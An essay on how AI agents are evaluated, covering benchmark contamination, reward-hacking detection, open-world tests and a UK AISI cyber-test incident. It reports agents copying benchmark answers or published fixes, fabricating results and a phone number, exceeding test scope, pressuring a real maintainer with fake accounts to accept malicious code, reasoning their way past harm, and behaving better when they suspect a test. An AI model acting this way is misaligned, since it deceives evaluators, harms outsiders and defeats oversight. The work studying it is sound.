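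| Benchmark | What the score recorded | What the transcripts showed |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web research | A correct answer | In eight cases, the agent had found the benchmark's own answer online |
| CORE-Bench and SciCode, scientific computing | A passing result | Some agents had written in plausible results instead of calculating them |
| AssistantBench | A failure | Some agents had found the answer but withheld it, because the instructions said not to guess |
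| *τ-bench*, airline tasks | An ordinary failure | Some agents had used the wrong credit card for a booking |
| *τ-bench*, with an official example harness | A normal score | The harness's worked examples included tasks from the test |

The last problem affected a whole set of results. Kapoor and colleagues found it only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that harness from their analysis.

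An agent that books a flight on the wrong credit card and one that stops and asks for help both score zero, but a company would much prefer the second. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference in 13 airline tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

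A more detailed count covered 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Runs in which the agent checked its work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because work may be easier to check on easy tasks.

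The researchers also compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 21 of the 36 would come out this way about one time in five. The result is good evidence that higher effort did not reliably help these models, but only weak evidence that it harmed them.

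The models date from 2025, and the "high" setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. In *SciResearch-Eval*, the simulated heating experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better at a higher setting, so the finding doesn't apply to every current model and task.

### Answers found during a run

The eight cases on AssistantBench are runtime contamination, in which an agent uses its tools to find a benchmark's answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of it. In the mildest, a search returns links that mention the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. In the second, the agent finds material behind the question, such as the article the question was taken from. In the most serious, the agent finds a page with both the question and its answer, and only has to copy the answer.

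Anthropic has measured how unintended solutions affect scores on BrowseComp, whose questions require long web searches. In March 2026, Anthropic improved its method for detecting these solutions and applied it to a test in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together. The method flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic then blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

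Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94%, which would have been too harsh because an agent that came across an answer might have solved the question without it. Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and again found 11 cases, but only five stayed correct. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

These small corrections don't show that runtime contamination is harmless in general. Anthropic was already blocking some known sources, so an evaluator that blocks none could see more cases.

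Software repair is more vulnerable, because the tasks come from public projects whose developers have already published the fixes. In 2026, Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, ran agents on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and in one that restricted access to the internet and to the project's later history. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with the restrictions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

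Cursor also used an AI agent to classify 731 transcripts from Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 runs, including the failures, it found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

The 63% of successes that involved a retrieved fix greatly overstates how much retrieval raised the score. Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 637 of the 731 runs, so about 401 successes involved a retrieved fix, but the restrictions lowered the score by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks. If the restrictions had no other effect, Opus 4.8 could have solved about 300 of the 401 tasks, or three-quarters, without the published fix. That is close to the eight in 11 that Opus 4.6 solved again on BrowseComp.

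The restrictions can still change which model looks better. The next table shows some of Cursor's results on the multilingual version of SWE-bench.

| Model and effort setting | Standard | Restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, Xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 points |
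| Claude Opus 4.6, Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |

Composer 2.5 is nearly three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and more than four points behind in the restricted one. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 13.4 points to 7.6. Jain gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The restrictions also reduce the apparent benefit of extra effort. Raising Opus 4.8's effort setting from Low to Max increased its standard score by 11.7 points but its restricted score by only 7.7. About a third of the gain in the standard harness may therefore have come from finding more published fixes.

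Cursor sells Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models Cursor tested, so it could benefit from showing that rivals' scores are inflated. It also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that Composer had the study's largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. Agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later project history from their environments, but Cursor used copies made before that change. An evaluator who uses the current environments should see fewer cases like the 9% in which agents found the fix in that history, though the fixes are still on the web.

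### When looking something up is legitimate

Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find web pages, so checking a clue against someone's biography is part of the task. Copying an answer from a page about BrowseComp is cheating, because no such page would exist for a new question.

Finding the article a question was based on is harder to classify. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* treats it as contamination because the article can narrow the search and let the agent skip the intended reasoning. That makes sense if the question is supposed to test reasoning from scattered clues, but if it is supposed to test the ability to find documents, finding the article is a success.

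Software repair raises the same difficulty. An engineer whose program depends on a public library should check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and using that fix is usually better than writing another. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has shown a useful ability. They reply that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if the environment changed slightly.

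Their reply is convincing when people use SWE-bench Pro to predict how well an agent will repair new bugs, which have no published fix. For users whose problems mostly have published solutions, the score with open access would be the better guide. Cursor's standard harness measured a mixture of repairing bugs and finding published fixes, so the result is hard to use for either purpose.

Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by saying in advance what is allowed. CAISI recommends clear rules in the task prompt and a shared standard for what agents may use on each benchmark. Written rules would also make transcripts easier to classify, because reviewers could compare the agent's actions with them.

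Agents do not always follow clear rules. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut in the data. Taking the shortcut raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the results as cheating. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points with the warning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

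### What isolation costs in realism

If rules are not enough, evaluators can remove the answers or block access to them, with varying strictness. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI allows no network access and deletes the project's later history. Cursor's restricted harness lets agents download software packages from approved sources but blocks everything else. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hides the history and blocks the main site where the fixes are published. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may still find ways around these measures.

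Cutting off an agent's internet access also prevents it from reading online documentation and searching for error messages, as programmers legitimately do. Its score may therefore understate how well it would do at work. Some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost could come from tasks for which it needed documentation rather than the fix.

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so documentation on the web can't have helped it much with these tasks. This suggests that losing access to documentation also had little effect on Opus 4.8's score, though Opus 4.8 may be better at using documentation.

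Anthropic used a less restrictive method when it tested Opus 4.6 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The model could search the live web, except for a list of blocked pages. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read every transcript and flagged possible leaks, which people then checked. Anthropic marked the answers in confirmed cases as wrong. This method keeps most of the web available, but a leak that the reviewer misses still raises the score. A better detector later found three more cases among the 2,500 questions, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

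Benchmarks can also use private code, so that agents can search the web freely without finding a published fix. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for unfair tests or misleading instructions, the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. They have to trust the benchmark's owner, which may also sell one of the models being tested.

### How reliable transcript reviewers are

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, and CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour such as cheating. At the rate in the BrowseComp case, where 11 of 1,266 runs contained a problem, a random sample of 50 transcripts would include none of those runs almost two-thirds of the time.

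Searching transcripts for keywords is faster than reading them, but unreliable. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on security puzzles. Some of the transcripts showed that the agent sometimes declined to carry out a step because it was "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "sorry" and "not able" found only a few cases, because models phrased their refusals in many ways, some of which contained none of those words.

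Evaluators use language models to review transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend starting with a general question and reading a varied sample by hand. Useful choices include runs that reached a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. This helps evaluators define a behaviour precisely before they ask a model to look for it in every transcript.

Auditors who use a model to review transcripts need to compare its labels with human ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the model flags 90% of them but also 2% of the honest runs. It will flag nine real cases and about 20 false ones. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged run, as CAISI did for the successful cheating it reported. To estimate how many cases the model missed, they also have to read a sample of the runs it did not flag.

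These reviewers' accuracy depends heavily on the evidence they receive. In *BAITBENCH*, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third model from an unrelated family agreed with each of them about as often. But the judges could see how each solution scored on the hidden test, and a large drop from the public score makes the answer nearly obvious. On a subtler task, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other flagged 21.0%.

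Reviewers do much worse when they have only the transcript and the cheating is subtle. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 programming transcripts, 249 of which contained no cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several side by side.

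These percentages are not the share of cases it caught. For each of the two labels, "honest" and "cheating", let P be the share of the reviewer's uses of the label that are correct, and R the share of the transcripts deserving the label that receive it. The researchers calculate

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

and average the two results. On a set this evenly balanced, guessing at random would give about 50%, and calling every transcript honest would give 33%. A score of 45% is therefore no better than guessing, though the improvement to 63% shows that comparison helps.

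The test was deliberately difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts with instructions to make the cheating subtle, and the researchers kept only those that passed human review. Ordinary cheating may be easier to detect, and newer reviewers may be better at detecting it.

Models can also miss faults in the benchmark. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the investigating agents identified poor test coverage as the problem in 4.1% of tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%. To notice poor coverage, a reviewer has to think of a wrong solution that would pass, which is harder than noticing that a correct one failed.

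Kirgis and colleagues argue that a language model that is a poor agent can still be a useful reviewer of transcripts, because looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing a task with thousands of steps. This is their answer to the objection that such reviews are just another evaluation that needs checking. Their argument seems right for visible events, such as a payment on the wrong card, but the results on subtle cheating suggest that it is less true when the reviewer has to judge whether plausible work was honest.

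### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers often can't do these audits themselves because published papers leave out the necessary information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different harnesses, one of which had changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

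A May 2026 audit examined the original papers for eight agent benchmarks and four older tests without tools. A single auditor read each paper and its public code, and scored each kind of information 1 if the developers disclosed it, 0.5 if they partly disclosed it and 0 if they did not.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
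| Harness, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of different kinds of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or identified its software environment precisely enough for another evaluator to be sure of using the same one. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20 each, and AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70.

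In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the extra questions about the harness slightly raise the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without them, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the questions lower it. The gap comes mainly from missing information about versions, costs and failures.

The audit is a small pilot, and another auditor could reasonably change several scores. It also measures disclosure, not quality, so a careful experiment with a short description would score badly, and a well-described experiment could still have a faulty grader. Several of the papers are from 2023 or soon after, so later reports that use the same benchmarks may disclose more.

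Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders check much of what the papers omit. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs, about 2.5 billion tokens. But published transcripts can put more questions and answers online, where future agents might find them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access instead when contamination, privacy or trade secrets are a concern.

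## Evidence from real work and live systems

Even after an audit fixes its tasks and graders, a benchmark leaves out any work that its designers couldn't specify and grade in advance. Some evaluators therefore give an agent a real job, or connect it to live services, and study what happens.

### Open-world evaluation

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for giving agents long, messy tasks in the real world and studying a few runs in detail instead of averaging hundreds. They argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a score can rise without the wider ability it is supposed to measure. An agent can also fail because a CAPTCHA or a usage limit stopped it, and nobody can step in to help on hundreds of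 tasks. Budgets limit benchmarks too. One Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000.

Kapoor and colleagues describe evaluations along five dimensions. The last column applies these to their first test, in which an agent had to publish an iPhone app.

| Dimension | What makes an evaluation open-world | The app test |
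|---|---|---|
| Openness | Live users, services or platforms | Apple's real review process |
| Complexity and duration | Days or weeks of human effort, in many linked steps | About 45 minutes of work, then ten days of waiting |
| Number of tasks | One or a few | One |
| Human intervention | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test | Five interventions |
| Method | Close study of transcripts | Records of every action, thought and screenshot |

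No single dimension decides the matter. A long run of Claude playing Pokémon counts as open-world although the game is a closed environment.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw harness, for a simple app because they wanted to know whether it could handle the paperwork around software, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved. Four of the five interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or a harness crash, and the fifth because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

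The transcript showed details that the outcome did not. When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one instead of asking. Checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975 of the $1,000 spent over the ten days. Partway through the wait, the agent found a way, unprompted, to cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, so a grader that checked only for publication would have passed a faulty product.

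Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't rank models, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by different agents. A single success shows that a task is feasible, but even an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time could pass its one attempt. Nobody can repeat the run exactly, and a later agent may find more help online. Experts have to judge the results, and they can miss things in transcripts that run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the agent. Classing the harness crash as bad luck, for example, was a judgement call.

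The researchers told the agent that it was being tested. They reasoned that a capable model might guess this anyway, and that success proves the ability whether or not the agent knows. This reasoning is right for ability, but knowing about the test may still have affected the agent's conduct. The agent knew that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged it to make up the telephone number.

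### Work that people judge

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In its October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of rubric items a model met, where the rubric listed the requirements that a human employee's work would have to satisfy. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

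Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which they still count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The items the models missed were often the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

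Epoch's November test included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model can lead the index and still miss the standard because the index compares models with one another, while the standard is a fixed threshold. The index also relies on benchmarks, which favour clearly defined tasks. In October the models did better on such tasks, like coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

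Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. This leaves only tasks that AI has so far failed, so "none met our standard" doesn't mean that AI does none of Epoch's work.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

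According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields. If both scores cover all 240, the best agent went from 6 acceptable projects to about 99 in 13 months. The standard error of the higher score is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise. A change to more lenient judges might explain part of it. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the early failures were finished work below a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A program could have caught many of the incomplete or malformed projects, but few of the finished ones that fell below standard.

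Human judges help mainly by catching work that is finished but poor. A designer can see that nobody will understand a chart, even when a program has confirmed that the file opens and contains the right numbers. Judges can also accept a good result that the evaluator didn't anticipate, which isn't possible when results are checked against a fixed list of expected records. But judges' standards differ. Epoch's rubric reflects the needs of one research group, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. Freelance projects also come with self-contained briefs, while employees have to gather context. This may be one reason agents succeed on two-fifths of the freelance projects but on none of Epoch's remaining tasks.

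Experts' time is expensive, so these samples tend to be small. An agent that could do 20% of tasks like Epoch's to the required standard would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The result is good evidence that agents can't do most of this work alone, but weak evidence about whether the true figure is nearer 0% or 20%. A sample of 240 projects is large enough to track progress and separate Fable 5.2 from the models that scored 21%, but too small to reliably separate two models three points apart.

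### Tests that reached outsiders

Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects are real work, but the results go only to judges. An agent with live internet access can affect people who never agreed to take part.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the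 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that the institute found no resulting harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took some unsanctioned actions.

A faulty test was part of the cause. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods. In a sealed environment, this would only have lowered the score, but here it led an agent to look for a way in through strangers. The testers also hadn't explicitly told the models not to deceive people, because they hadn't thought that models with safety training needed that instruction.

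The institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe. A sealed simulation would also have hidden its most important feature, which was that Mythos 5 wrongly described the real people it targeted on the live internet as invented characters in the exercise. In a simulation that description would have been true, and an evaluator couldn't have told whether the model had checked it or simply assumed it.

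Anthropic had reported three other incidents a few days earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access, so its actions were more excusable than those of Mythos 5 in the British test.

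The next cases came from more ordinary activity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. The cases show that such actions happen outside hacking tests, but a collection of examples can't show how often.

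Both organisations then restricted their tests. AISI no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default. It has been adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. Monitoring alone may not be enough, since in one of Anthropic's incidents its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate.

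### Replaying the July test

The institute rebuilt the situation with emulated tools and no internet connection to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the summary of earlier work that the agent carried forward just before the worst action.

1. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones.
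2. They added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real.
3. In one set of runs, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns.
4. In another, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. This resembles the gap between refusing in chat and acting with tools, except that here the model was given the same information about the same situation in both conditions.

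Facts about the victim had made no difference. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs. Three failures after such a plain order are still worrying, but the comparison suggests that the lack of this instruction mattered in July.

Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The size of the gap depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. "Continuing" also includes preparing an attack, so not every such run reached a harmful act.

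Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. It gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file written for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was human, and a model needs bad arguments mainly to defend a false answer. The comparison with less capable Claude models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than they did, so a lack of ability can't be the explanation.

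### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The institute also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was common. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason they gave when they did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
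|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
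| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but only Opus 5.5 stopped mainly because it judged the attack wrong. GPT-5.5 mostly reported that it couldn't carry out an attack, so a more skilled model with the same attitude might attack. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. The 60% for Mythos 5 is not an estimate of how it behaves in everyday use, because the scenarios reproduce the pressures of the July test.

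The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. A model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score makes it look safer than it is.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let q be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test of its conduct, a its attack rate in those runs, and b its attack rate in the others. Then

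observed attack rate = q × a + (1 - q) × b

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects it is being tested and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 2% of runs, the observed attack rate is 59%. If a later version is suspicious in 98% of runs, the observed rate falls to about 1%, even though it still attacks in 60% of the runs where it isn't suspicious. Better training that lowered that 60% to 1% would produce about the same observed rate. Users would be much safer after the better training but no safer after the rise in suspicion, because a model has less reason to be suspicious outside tests.

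Evaluators can't reliably identify the runs in which the model had no suspicion, so comparing only those runs doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Either it had often suspected this without writing it down, or the question gave it the idea. The unsuspicious runs may also come from different scenarios than the suspicious ones. A better experiment would vary only the signs that each scenario is artificial and measure how the attack rate changes.

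There are other reasons not to take the low rates at face value. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3% of runs in the new scenarios and Opus 5 in 1%, yet both often continued the attack in the replay of the July test. The replay was harder to back out of because it began with an attack already under way. Still, the models' good conduct in one simulation did not carry over to another, and there is even less reason to assume that it carries over to live work. Opus 5.5 behaved well in both, but the researchers think its greater awareness of testing may explain part of the improvement.

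This evidence doesn't show that the newer models are only pretending to behave well. A model that has learned to recognise improper acts may also be better at recognising situations evaluators have invented. AISI says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause.

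A model that believes its surroundings are fake can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. But this belief doesn't excuse Astra's attacks, which were outside its instructions even in a simulation. Models can also hold the same belief about real systems. OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, and Mythos 5 acted on it in July.

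### Realism, outsiders and repeatability

Live access is most valuable for finding behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. Designers of a closed environment decide in advance whom an agent can reach, and the institute's designers had not expected their agent to target a stranger. Once an evaluator knows what to look for, a live connection adds less. The July test produced one severe attack on real people, while the replays produced 225 runs per model under controlled conditions without harming anyone.

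But those replays were less realistic. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July events because the model was too suspicious of the simulation. As models get better at detecting artificial environments, evaluators will have to work harder to make them convincing, or accept that the results are weaker evidence of how models behave elsewhere.

Evaluators can get much of this realism without using live systems. Epoch's staff and the freelance judges assess real work without sending it to the public. When evaluators need to test how an outside system reacts, they can limit what the agent may do alone. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two practice runs before submission to spare Apple's reviewers, watched the real run daily, and left the final release to a human. They also recommend having a second agent watch the first in real time, because their daily checks missed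 the invented telephone number.

Requiring human approval works for a single app but is impractical for hundreds of runs in which an agent clicks through websites all day. A general suspension of web access is therefore a reasonable response to actions that evaluators can't undo. However, it means Anthropic's internal evaluations now can't test how Claude handles a recently changed site, or whether it would refrain from submitting a real form when nothing prevents it from doing so.
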